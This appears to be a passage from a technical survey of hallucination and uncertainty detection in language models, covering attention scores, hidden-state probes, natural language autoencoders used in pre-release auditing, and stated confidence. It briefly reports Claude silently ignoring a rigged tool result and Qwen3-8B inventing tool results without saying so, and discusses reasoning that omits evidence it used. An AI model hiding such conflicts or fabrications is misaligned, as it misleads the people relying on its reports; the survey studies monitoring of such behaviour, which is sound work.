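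Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, a token has a probability of 0.8, and the previous token's confidence was 0.9. If the attention weight is 0.8, the new confidence is $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.76$. If the weight is 0.1, the new confidence is $0.4 + 0.045 = 0.445$. The token adds 0.27 to the sum of negative logs in the first case and 0.81 in the second, although its probability is the same.

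The previous token's confidence also affects the result. With an attention weight of 0.8 and a previous confidence of 0.3, the result is 0.52. A low-confidence token therefore lowers the confidence of the tokens that follow, even if the model gives them high probabilities. This helps when a model writes something wrong and then continues fluently from it.

Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for base models, so attention has even more influence than in this example. For models further trained to follow instructions, which are the ones most people use, they replace the token's probability with a signal based on token entropy and set $\alpha$ to 0.9, so attention counts for much less.

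### How much attention adds

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on nine open models, from 360 million to 70 billion parameters, and twelve datasets of questions, summaries and translations. RAUQ added 0.3% to the running time, compared with 450% for semantic entropy. They scored methods mainly by the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). It measures how much the average quality of the remaining answers improves as a supervisor discards the most doubtful ones, up to half, on a scale from 0 for discarding at random to 1 for the best possible order. These are the averages over all twelve datasets for four base models.

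| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Gemma-2 9B | Falcon-3 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.413 | 0.335 | 0.422 | 0.351 |
| Perplexity | 0.370 | 0.331 | 0.385 | 0.326 |
| Sequence probability | 0.342 | 0.291 | 0.357 | 0.301 |
| SAR | 0.285 | 0.309 | 0.338 | 0.275 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.230 | 0.240 | 0.257 | 0.268 |

RAUQ has the highest average for each model, but its lead over perplexity is modest. Its AUROC, averaged over the same models and the three kinds of task, was 0.716, against 0.710 for perplexity. For Llama-3.1 8B, about half of the PRR gain over perplexity comes from SciQ, a dataset of science questions. Perplexity did unusually badly there (0.244), and sequence probability did nearly as well as RAUQ (0.459 against 0.506). RAUQ also scores 0.388 and 0.395 on Llama-3.1 8B in two of the paper's other comparisons, so gaps of a few hundredths are weak evidence.

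The results for other models are mixed. Across two instruction-tuned models, RAUQ averaged 0.379, compared with 0.365 for plain token entropy. Vazhentsev and colleagues rank RAUQ second on question answering with Llama-3.1 70B, but their table shows eight methods with higher scores.

They also removed parts of the formula to see what each contributed. These are the average PRR values for Llama-3.1 8B.

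| What the score uses | PRR |
|---|---|
| Token probability only (perplexity) | 0.370 |
| Token probability and attention | 0.388 |
| Token probability and the previous token's confidence | 0.330 |
| All three (RAUQ) | 0.413 |

Carrying confidence forward makes the uncertainty estimate worse unless attention controls how much carries over. Attention alone is a poor signal. When Vazhentsev and colleagues adapted an older attention-only score to use their selected heads, it reached 0.144. A supervisor should therefore treat attention as a low-compute addition to token probabilities.

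A provider could run RAUQ itself and return one number per answer without exposing any weights. For closed models, Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest reading attention from an open model as a stand-in but leave this to future work.

### Classifiers that learn from attention

With marked answers, a supervisor can train a classifier to find the useful heads. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, built one for tasks where the model has a document to work from. For each head, they calculate the average weight on the document's tokens, $A_{\text{context}}$, and on the tokens the model has already written, $A_{\text{new}}$, and combine them into a lookback ratio:

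$LR = \dfrac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}} + A_{\text{new}}}$

If 100 document tokens share 0.6 of a head's attention and 10 new tokens share 0.4, the averages per token are 0.006 and 0.04. The ratio is the document average divided by the sum of the two averages, or 0.13. Llama-2-7B-Chat has 1,024 heads, so each generated token gets 1,024 ratios. Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over a stretch of text and fit a logistic regression to predict whether the stretch contains a hallucination.

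The classifier using attention weights was trained on the model's answers to questions and tested on summaries. When the test passages were already divided into correct and hallucinated spans, its AUROC fell from 0.912 on question answering to 0.853 on summaries. A supervisor watching live output doesn't have these divisions. With windows of eight tokens instead, AUROC fell from 0.871 to 0.661. The AUROC of a classifier using hidden states fell further, from 0.973 to 0.577.

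Vazhentsev and colleagues ran a harder test across ten datasets. Lookback Lens had an average PRR of 0.495 when it trained on the same task it was tested on, better than RAUQ's 0.432. When it trained on the other nine datasets instead, its average fell to 0.166. The six other trained methods in the comparison also scored far below RAUQ on tasks they had not trained on.

*A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) introduces UHead, which replaces the logistic regression with a small transformer of about 10 million parameters. Its inputs are each head's attention weights on the last few tokens and the highest token probabilities, and it scores each claim in a text separately. It adds about 5% to the running time. Shelmanov and colleagues trained it on biographies written by Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o marking the claims, and tested it on seven other subjects.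 They measured PR-AUC, which is roughly the average share of flagged claims that are false as the supervisor flags more claims. On books, UHead scored 0.40, Lookback Lens 0.26, and random flagging 0.11. UHead beat Lookback Lens on all eight subjects, by 0.04 to 0.22.

A version of UHead for Gemma 2 9B, trained only on English biographies, also worked in other languages. Its PR-AUC on Chinese biographies was 0.54, compared with 0.23 for random flagging. Adding hidden states to UHead's inputs lowered PR-AUC on biographies from 0.642 to 0.589, apparently because the classifier overfitted.

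This is better evidence of transfer than there is for Lookback Lens, but the tasks were all alike. In each one, the model wrote from memory about a well-known person, place, work or event, and GPT-4o labeled both the training and test claims. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not include UHead in their harsher test. For now, a supervisor has good reason to train a classifier if they have plenty of labeled answers from the task at hand, and is otherwise safer using RAUQ.

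The numbering of heads is arbitrary, which creates another problem when moving to a new model. Swapping two heads in a layer, together with their matrices, leaves the model's output unchanged. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios at matching positions in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers of 32 heads, and found a correlation of 0.04 for the same hallucinated token. The paper's classifier, also called LEMON, gives the same score whatever the order of the heads within each layer, so it can learn from marked answers by several models and then score answers from a model it has never seen. Across 16 models and six datasets, its largest AUROC gain over the best competing method was 0.14. LEMON also uses token probabilities, so attention may not account for all of that gain.

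### Which hallucinations attention catches

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) separates hallucinations into two types. An extrinsic hallucination is a false or invented answer to a question the model has to answer from its training. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts or goes beyond the text in the prompt. If a passage in the prompt gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the answer is factually correct but still an intrinsic hallucination.

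Across six open models, semantic entropy was best at detecting extrinsic hallucinations but did poorly on intrinsic ones, where a misleading passage can produce the same wrong answer every time. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on passages that contradict themselves, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 and perplexity had 0.504, both close to chance. RAUQ scored 0.709, and a version that averages attention over the whole prompt scored 0.722.

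Hajji and colleagues attribute this to how much the model draws on the supplied text. That can't be the main reason for RAUQ's advantage here, because standard RAUQ uses only attention to the preceding token and already achieves nearly all of the gain. They also chose $\alpha$ by trying nine values on the test benchmarks, which makes the attention methods look better than they would on new data.

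Combining all the datasets reduced the advantage. For Qwen, RAUQ and perplexity then both had an AUROC of 0.784. A combined score can also overstate the performance of a method that only distinguishes one dataset from another. For Mistral-7B, RAUQ scores were higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, but Hajji and colleagues report that the signal was less clear within a single dataset.

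Reasoning errors may affect attention differently. More and Pawar (2026), in *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, found that errors in mathematics coincided with sudden increases in how widely attention was spread. Their measure raised AUC by up to 0.076 over output-based methods, but they tested only two small Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

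Uncertainty scores based on attention often miss common misconceptions, as do scores based on repeated answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined Llama-3.1 8B's answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular falsehoods. Of the 20 answers that RAUQ scored as most doubtful, 19 were wrong, but so were 10 of the 20 it scored as least doubtful, and most of those 10 repeated widespread false beliefs.

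### Why a heat map misleads people

An interface might shade the words of a 1,000-word document by how much attention they received while the model wrote a 100-word answer. A model with 1,024 heads produces over 100 million of these weights, so the designer has to decide what to show. Averaging the heads can remove signs that an answer is wrong. When Vazhentsev and colleagues averaged the heads within a layer, the difference in attention between right and wrong answers largely disappeared. Showing a single head keeps the detail, but a person who learns to read that head can't apply the skill to the head in the same position in another model.

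The darkest words in a heat map may also be attention sinks, tokens that collect a disproportionate share of attention. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) links hallucinations to these sinks and shows mathematically that earlier attention-based detectors implicitly depend on them. The paper's classifier favored sinks with large value vectors, the vectors that an attention head averages. A heat map shows only the attention weights, so a reader can't tell sinks with large value vectors from other sinks or from words that matter to the answer.

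Even an accurate map of the right head would give a person little to check. The warning at "falcon" was a low weight on the preceding word, which would appear as a pale square and give no information about the portrait. Dark shading on a source document is riskier because a reader may mistake it for a citation and conclude that the shaded passage supports the answer, when the weights show only that a head attended to it. UHead provides one score per claim, which at least lets the supervisor see which claim to check, but only tests with users can show whether people act on it.

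## Reading hidden states with probes

In an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, each token has a hidden state at every layer, a list of 4,096 unlabelled numbers that nobody can read by eye. A probe learns from answers marked right or wrong which combinations of these numbers tend to go with a right answer. Running a probe takes little computation because the model already produces the hidden states as it writes. As with attention weights, the supervisor needs access to the model's internals (white-box access) or a provider willing to run the probe.

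The idea dates from about 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to estimate, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, credit them with showing that an added probe estimates this better than a model trained to write out its estimate. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a classifier on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. Semantic entropy probes, which followed in 2024, predict semantic entropy from a single pass, so they need repeated answers only during training.

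### Building a probe

Suppose a supervisor wants a probe for a model that answers questions about the news. The model first answers several thousand questions for which the supervisor has reference answers, while a program saves the hidden states. For two of the models in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 paper from the companies Goodfire and Eternis, 11,835 answers to 3,945 questions were enough.

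A grader then marks each answer right or wrong. For open questions, the grader is usually another language model, which can accept different wordings of the same answer. The probe learns to predict the grader's marks, so it also learns any consistent mistakes in them.

The next choice is which hidden states to use. Middle and later layers tend to work best (layers 19 to 24 of 36 in the paper's main forecasting model). The simplest position is the last token before the answer, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. If the probe also reads tokens where the model drafts its answer or states a probability, it may only copy that answer or probability. GLM-4.7-Flash, another model in the paper, often drafted its answer early, and only 423 of its 2,960 test answers had clean reasoning and a usable stated confidence.

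A linear probe has the form

$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \dfrac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one learned weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. Take a hidden state of only two numbers, (2, -1), with weights (0.5, 0.3) and $b = 0.1$. The sum is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 that the answer is right. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each wrong one. At 0.69, a right answer costs 0.37 and a wrong one 1.17. The model's own weights usually stay frozen.

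A single token may miss a doubt that showed up elsewhere in the answer. Pooling combines the hidden states $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of many tokens into one object of fixed size, which then goes into the same linear formula. Goodfire and Eternis tried three kinds:

$\phi_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i$

$\phi_{\text{attention}} = \sum_i a_i x_i, \quad a = \text{softmax}(x_1 \cdot q, \dots, x_N \cdot q)$

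$\phi_{\text{covariance}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (L^{\top} x_i)(R^{\top} x_i)^{\top}$

Mean pooling dilutes a brief signal. If one number in the hidden state is 0 at three tokens and 4 at the fourth, its mean is only 1. Attention pooling learns a vector $q$ that sets each token's weight. With $q = 1$ in this example, the fourth token gets 95% of the weight and the pooled value is 3.8.

Covariance pooling records which numbers in the hidden state rise and fall together. Two numbers that both go from 1 to -1 each have a mean of zero, and their average product is 1. If one of them goes from -1 to 1 instead, the means are still zero but the average product is -1. The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ each first reduce the hidden state to 64 numbers. Even so, such a probe on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model has over half a million weights, which is a lot to fit from a few thousand marked answers.

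The training loss pushes a probe's output towards the true frequency, so some probes are calibrated without further correction. Others, like surprisal scores, need correcting with Platt scaling or isotonic regression fitted on held-out labelled answers. On the forecasting model, attention probes ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident.

Testing a probe on a random sample of the same questions is too easy. Yax and colleagues hold back whole topics, for example training on surgery and pharmacology and testing on ophthalmology. Repeated answers to one question must stay on the same side of the split, and the margin of error should come from resampling questions, because ten answers to one question aren't ten independent tests. Retraining the probe on shuffled marks is another check, since its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. The supervisor should also rescale the token probabilities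 and the stated confidence on the same marked answers and see whether the probe still beats them.

### The forecasting study

Both companies behind *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* have an interest in its results. Goodfire develops tools for reading models' internals, and its research agent, Silico, ran the experiments with human feedback. Eternis makes the main model in the study, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. A typical prompt contains a question and five news articles. The model reasons, then outputs a short answer with an estimated probability that the answer is right.

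The researchers trained 756 probes, one for every combination of 36 layers, three kinds of pooling and seven points in the reasoning. They picked a covariance probe that reads layer 21 late in the reasoning. On 3,020 answers to 302 test questions, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 were right 44% of the time.

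However, the AUROC values were nearly equal, at 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence. A supervisor who only wants to know which answers to check first would gain little or nothing from the probe.

Rescaling the stated number would probably have done as well. A table that turns 0.93 into 0.70 and 0.75 into 0.44 takes marked answers to build, as the probe does, but no access to hidden states, and it needs far fewer marks than half a million weights do. Goodfire and Eternis did not try this on forecasts. They did on mathematics, where they trained probes on one set of problems and tested them on 580 answers to harder competition problems. For a copy of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled stated number had the lower ECE, 0.125 against 0.143. (They put the gap at 0.040, which doesn't match those two values.)

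The evidence for probes is stronger in the other models. The table compares probes with raw stated confidence on forecasts, and with the best signal that doesn't use hidden states on mathematics, where rescaling that signal is allowed.

| Model and task | AUROC, probe | AUROC, alternative | ECE, probe | ECE, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, forecasts | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
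| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.768 | 0.669 | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.783 | 0.691 | 0.102 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3-8B trained for calibration, mathematics | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

Rescaling can't raise AUROC, which measures ranking, so the AUROC gains are the best evidence in the paper that hidden states add information. After the researchers removed answers whose reasoning revealed a probability, the gain for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, and the interval just includes zero. On mathematics, both models' intervals exclude zero.

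The headline result may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers seem to have chosen the best of the 756 probes using the same 302 questions that they used for the final score. They chose the GLM and mathematics probes on separate validation questions, so those figures are less likely to be inflated in this way.

The forecasting probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two other news sources. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on Sky Sports questions, and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera questions. The probe was still badly calibrated on the Al Jazeera questions, worse than stated confidence had been on the original questions. The AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on the Al Jazeera questions, and rescaling the scores could not raise it. Reading hidden states would have been justified if the probe still ranked those answers well, but the paper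 does not report the probe's AUROC on them.

### Before the reasoning starts

Probes that read only the prompt reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Such a probe gives all ten answers to a question the same score, so it can only separate easy questions from hard ones. The probe that reads late in the reasoning did no better overall, which suggests that it too mostly measures how hard the question is, and that a supervisor shouldn't rely on it to choose between two answers to the same question.

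Some of that difficulty is visible in the prompt. The forecasting model was right 86% to 94% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer and about 30% of the time when none did. A probe could score well largely by detecting whether an article mentioned the correct answer. That would still be useful, but the supervisor would learn more about the articles than about the model's judgement.

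Goodfire and Eternis also made a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it usually reached after reasoning, and its stated confidence hardly changed. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. They then trained a classifier on the spread of the immediate answers to decide when the model could skip its reasoning. This reduced the number of generated tokens by 30% to 47% with no measurable loss of accuracy. The classifier uses token probabilities, so if the provider returns these, a supervisor could do something similar without a probe.

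### Evidence that the reasoning leaves out

A forecast may depend on an article that the chain of thought never mentions. To look for such cases, the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts of 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them, the stated probability changed by more than 0.05. In 107 of those (23%), the reasoning text changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt.

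They then compared the score of an attention probe at layer 20 with and without the article. In the 107 silent cases, the score moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Its average shift was 0.065, compared with 0.088 in cases where the stated probability moved as much and the reasoning changed too.

A second test added a fake article to each of 489 prompts. The model adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81.2% of the questions, and adopted it without mentioning it on 2.5% (12 questions). Across both tests, the size of the probe's shift had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the forecast's shift. The correlation for the reasoning text was 0.215, but that figure covers only the test that removed articles, so the two aren't directly comparable.

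Goodfire and Eternis call the probe a lie detector, which is an overstatement. The probe and the model's stated probability both estimate whether the answer is right, so one would expect them to rise and fall together. The probe doesn't identify the article that mattered, and nothing in these tests shows that the model was concealing it. Some of the 107 cases may also be noise, because each probability is an average of just three runs.

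In practice, a supervisor can see the probe's output change only by running the model with and without the article. The model's stated probability also changes between those runs, so the supervisor can learn that the article mattered without reading any hidden states.

### What a probe learns far from its training data

Yax and colleagues asked what a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy. They tested ten small open models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model first estimated, without answering, how likely it was to get a question right. These estimates barely tracked accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. Training with a probe raised the correlation to 0.73 on held-out topics.

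The two figures don't compare text with hidden states in the same model, because the second comes from a model in which Yax and colleagues trained extra weights together with the probe. With these weights switched on, the model can no longer answer questions, so a supervisor would run it alongside the original. The result shows that training can bring out a useful signal, but not that a simple probe could have read one from the original model's hidden states.

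They then compared the probe's output with two properties of the answers. Accuracy was the probability that the original model gave to the correct option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities $p$ were, whichever option they favoured:

$\text{consistency} = 1 - \dfrac{H(p)}{\ln M}$

Here $H$ is entropy and $M$ is the number of options. Consistency is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability.

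Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three, including the right one. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01 and its consistency is 0.88. A probe that tracks accuracy would flag the answer, but one that tracks consistency would indicate that the model is very likely right.

The probe tracked accuracy on arithmetic, where the held-back questions closely resembled the training questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, its output correlated 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On held-back medical topics, it tracked consistency (0.94) more closely than accuracy (0.81). The correlation with accuracy stayed fairly high there because a competent model is usually right when it strongly favours one option. But the probe gave high scores to many medical questions that the model almost always got wrong, and no score fell below 25%, the accuracy expected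 from guessing.

Of the same models, those trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely the probe's output tracked consistency instead of accuracy. The probes learned to track consistency early in training and picked up accuracy later, mostly for questions like the ones they had seen.

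This leaves confident errors undetected on new topics. If a model has learned a false belief as firmly as a true one, it may represent both in the same way, and a probe then can't tell them apart. Training the probe on answers marked right or wrong supplies the missing information, but only for questions similar to the marked ones. A probe can learn that the model is often wrong about a certain retinal disease if it is trained on many ophthalmology questions, but not if it is trained only on questions about surgery.

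Liang and colleagues found that hidden states helped most on confident errors, which seems to contradict this. The two results are compatible if Liang and colleagues' probes were trained on marked questions similar to the test questions. Yax and colleagues also studied only small models answering without a chain of thought, and a larger model might behave differently.

For multiple-choice questions, anyone with the option probabilities can calculate consistency directly, so on topics far from the probe's training data, a resource-intensive probe may give the supervisor little more than the token probabilities. To check whether the probe was simply picking up these probabilities at the end of the network, Yax and colleagues moved it to the middle. It still tracked consistency there but lost most of its ability to track accuracy.

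### Translating hidden states into sentences

A probe measures one property that its builder chose in advance. Other tools describe a hidden state in words, which can reveal things nobody thought to look for. One such tool is an activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a mix of tasks and report that the oracles matched or beat the best existing methods on tests of auditing, the search for hidden problems in a model.

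Training an oracle requires examples with known answers. Natural language autoencoders avoid this. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how they built them at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. One language model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state $h$ into a written explanation $z$. A second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the hidden state from the explanation alone. Training reduces the error

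$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\, \lVert h - \text{reconstruction}(z) \rVert^2$

Both models first learn from Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each hidden state. Without this step, the verbalizer produced nonsense. The formula does not require the explanation to be true, or even readable.

Anthropic uses these tools to audit its models before release. In one case, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a second method for tracing its computation supported this. A supervisor who saw only the final answer would have had no sign that the tool had returned a wrong result.

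In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) set up a test closer to hallucination. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Some explanations of its hidden states contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as fake. Averaging the hidden states over more tokens made such phrases more common, until the window grew longer than the invented passage. But the results varied so much between training runs that they did not use this test to compare versions of the autoencoder.

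### Invented details in the explanations

The explanations contain many false statements. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. They had a language model split each explanation into claims and compare them with the text that the hidden state came from. Between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. One sentence gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained "Kristopher Ellis" and, a few words later, "Tracy Ellzell".

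Yet the explanations were informative enough that another language model, reading only an explanation, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The percentage of unsupported claims somewhat overstates the problem, because a correct statement about the model's plans would presumably count as unsupported if the text didn't mention them.

Invented details persist through training because they can help the reconstructor. For example, a wrong name still indicates that the passage is about someone's real name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction most. Deleting a false claim on the right subject harmed it more than deleting an unrelated one. In their Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on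 three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this weakness by having a monitor model score a true account of a hidden state against alternatives. The true account scored higher than accounts of other hidden states in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher only 56% to 64% of the time, where 50% is chance, when the alternative was a fluent account of the same hidden state with one, two or four falsified claims. An account can therefore be specific enough to identify its hidden state and still be wrong about the detail a supervisor cares about.

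Activation oracles have similar problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' written answers were too generic to check. The paper itself found that the confidence the oracles stated in words was usually too high, so a supervisor who asks an oracle whether a model is sure has to calibrate the oracle's confidence as well as the model's.

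Some practices make the explanations safer to use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than names and quotations, and give more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens, because these were more often true. Researchers using oracles have sampled several answers and kept only those that agree. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones, which improved accuracy substantially. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. Like Lek and colleagues, they could check only claims about the text. Claims about what the model believes have no reference answer, so a supervisor should treat them as leads to test by other means, as the Anthropic auditors did with the 491 case.

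## Getting the model to report its own uncertainty

Most supervisors see only a model's text, but they can still ask the model how sure it is, which adds only a few tokens to an answer. The model produces this report the same way it produces the rest of its text, so a statement like "95% sure" can be wrong, just as its factual claims can. Supervisors have to check such reports against outcomes before relying on them, and developers who want informative reports usually have to train the model to give them.

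### Ways of asking

The supervisor can ask the model how confident it is before or after it answers. Before it answers, the model can only rate the question, so its rating can't separate good attempts from bad ones. Yax and colleagues found that small models are also bad at rating questions in advance.

A confidence rating made after the model answers can take the answer and its working into account. But the answer is then part of the text the model is continuing, so the model may just produce a rating that supports it. A supervisor can try to avoid this by copying the question and answer into a new conversation and asking for a rating there.

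*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of questions. When the models stated their confidence as a number, it was usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE). All of these models had gone through preference training, which can distort token probabilities, and all are now long out of date.

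Small models do much worse when simply asked for a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested Google's open model Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 trivia questions. The model gave nearly the highest possible confidence to 97.7% of its answers, although only 57.2% were right. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.554, against 0.701 for token entropy and up to 0.837 for a probe on its hidden states.

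Asking the model to discuss its doubts before it gives a number improves calibration a little. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained only to answer correctly. On the kind of question it was trained on, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.37 to 0.34, and the average output grew from 92 tokens to 224. On other kinds, ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39.

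The wording of the request can matter far more. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, added different notes to the same request to collect a wide range of confidence ratings. In a pilot, one model gave ratings of roughly 10% to 20% with a note to assume it was probably wrong, and 95% to 100% without a note. The company that writes a product's hidden instructions therefore has a lot of control over the rating, and a supervisor shouldn't use a threshold chosen for one prompt with another.

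Numerical confidence estimates are easy to score against outcomes. Hedging words, such as "probably" or "I think", fit into individual sentences, so they can show which claim in a paragraph is doubtful. But to score them, researchers first have to assign each expression a number. They usually have a second language model do this, using examples based on how people interpret the words.

If the provider returns token probabilities, a supervisor can combine the two approaches. Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether an answer was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. That probability can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas a model that writes percentages tends to reuse a few round numbers.

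### Calibrated and faithful confidence

A model's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its answers are right, and faithful if it matches the model's internal signal. Researchers usually estimate that signal from token probabilities, hidden states or the agreement between repeated answers.

Suppose a model gives the same answer in 90% of its samples on some group of questions, but only 60% of its answers are right. Stating 90% confidence would be faithful to the internal signal, the agreement among samples, but overconfident. To be calibrated, the model would have to state 60%, which would be unfaithful. Its stated confidence can be both faithful and calibrated only where the internal signal is itself calibrated.

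A supervisor deciding whether to rely on an answer needs calibration. Faithful confidence is useful because it puts into text a signal that the supervisor would otherwise have to get from the provider or estimate from repeated answers. The supervisor can then correct the number using marked answers, as with any other score. But a faithful report misses the same errors as the signal behind it. If a model wrongly answers "Sydney" every time, its faithful confidence in that answer is close to 100%.

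### How faithfully reasoning models word their doubt

A reasoning model's chain of thought is full of phrases such as "wait" and "this must be", which readers may take as signs of how sure it is. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the wording follows the internal signal. They split each chain into steps $s_i$ and gave every step two scores between 0 and 1. Decisiveness, $D$, measures how certain the wording sounds, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose scores agreed well with human ratings. Internal confidence, $C$, is an estimate from the model's computation. The faithfulness of a step is

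$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|$

They estimated $C$ in three ways. The first combines token probabilities with hidden states and carries confidence forward from earlier steps. The second uses only the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The third restarts the model ten times from the same point and counts how many continuations agree with the original step. Each chain has up to 20 steps, so a single answer can require up to 200 extra continuations.

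These are averages for two of the seven models on a mathematics olympiad (AIME) and a set of very hard expert questions (HLE).

| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Decisiveness | $C$, hidden states | $C$, token probabilities | $C$, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.834 | 0.763 | 0.909 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.063 | 0.680 | 0.714 | 0.726 | 0.653 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.753 | 0.885 | 0.795 | 0.787 |
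| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.112 | 0.545 | 0.820 | 0.607 | 0.700 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B got only 6.3% of the HLE questions right, yet its wording was not much less decisive than on AIME. This shows that tone is a poor guide to whether the final answer is right, though it doesn't directly measure calibration, because a chain can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer. The internal estimates fell too, but only to between 0.65 and 0.73, so a perfectly faithful model would still have sounded fairly sure.

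Overall faithfulness, averaged across the range of confidence each model used, was between 0.66 and 0.78 for these two models, depending on the estimator. Average decisiveness and average confidence can match even when the two differ greatly at individual steps. On legal questions, DeepSeek-R1-8B had an average decisiveness of 0.666 and an average token-based confidence of 0.674, but its faithfulness was 0.793, which means the two typically differed by about 0.2 at each step.

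The measured gap between wording and confidence depends on the estimator. QwQ-32B's wording on HLE understated its confidence by 0.275 according to the first estimator and by 0.062 according to the token-based one. Part of this difference comes from arbitrary scales. The token-based estimator takes a score with no upper limit, divides it by 8 and caps the result at 1. A raw score of 6 becomes 0.75, but dividing by 10 would make it 0.6 and change the sentence's faithfulness score. The faithfulness formula also doesn't require wording and confidence to rise and fall together, so a model whose internal confidence stays near 0.7 can score well by sounding 70% sure in every sentence.

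For these reasons, the comparisons between models are more informative than the scores. Gani and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions of the same models without reasoning training, and found that this training alone did not make the wording more faithful. Prompts that had helped ordinary models express doubt mostly did not help reasoning models.

### Where stated confidence comes from

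When a model's stated confidence is poor, the model may lack the information to do better, or it may fail to use information it has. Miao and Ungar argue for the second explanation. They had the base version of Qwen2.5-7B attempt each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of right answers from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The probe's output correlated with accuracy at 0.80. They trained a second probe to predict the confidence the model stated when asked only for a rating.

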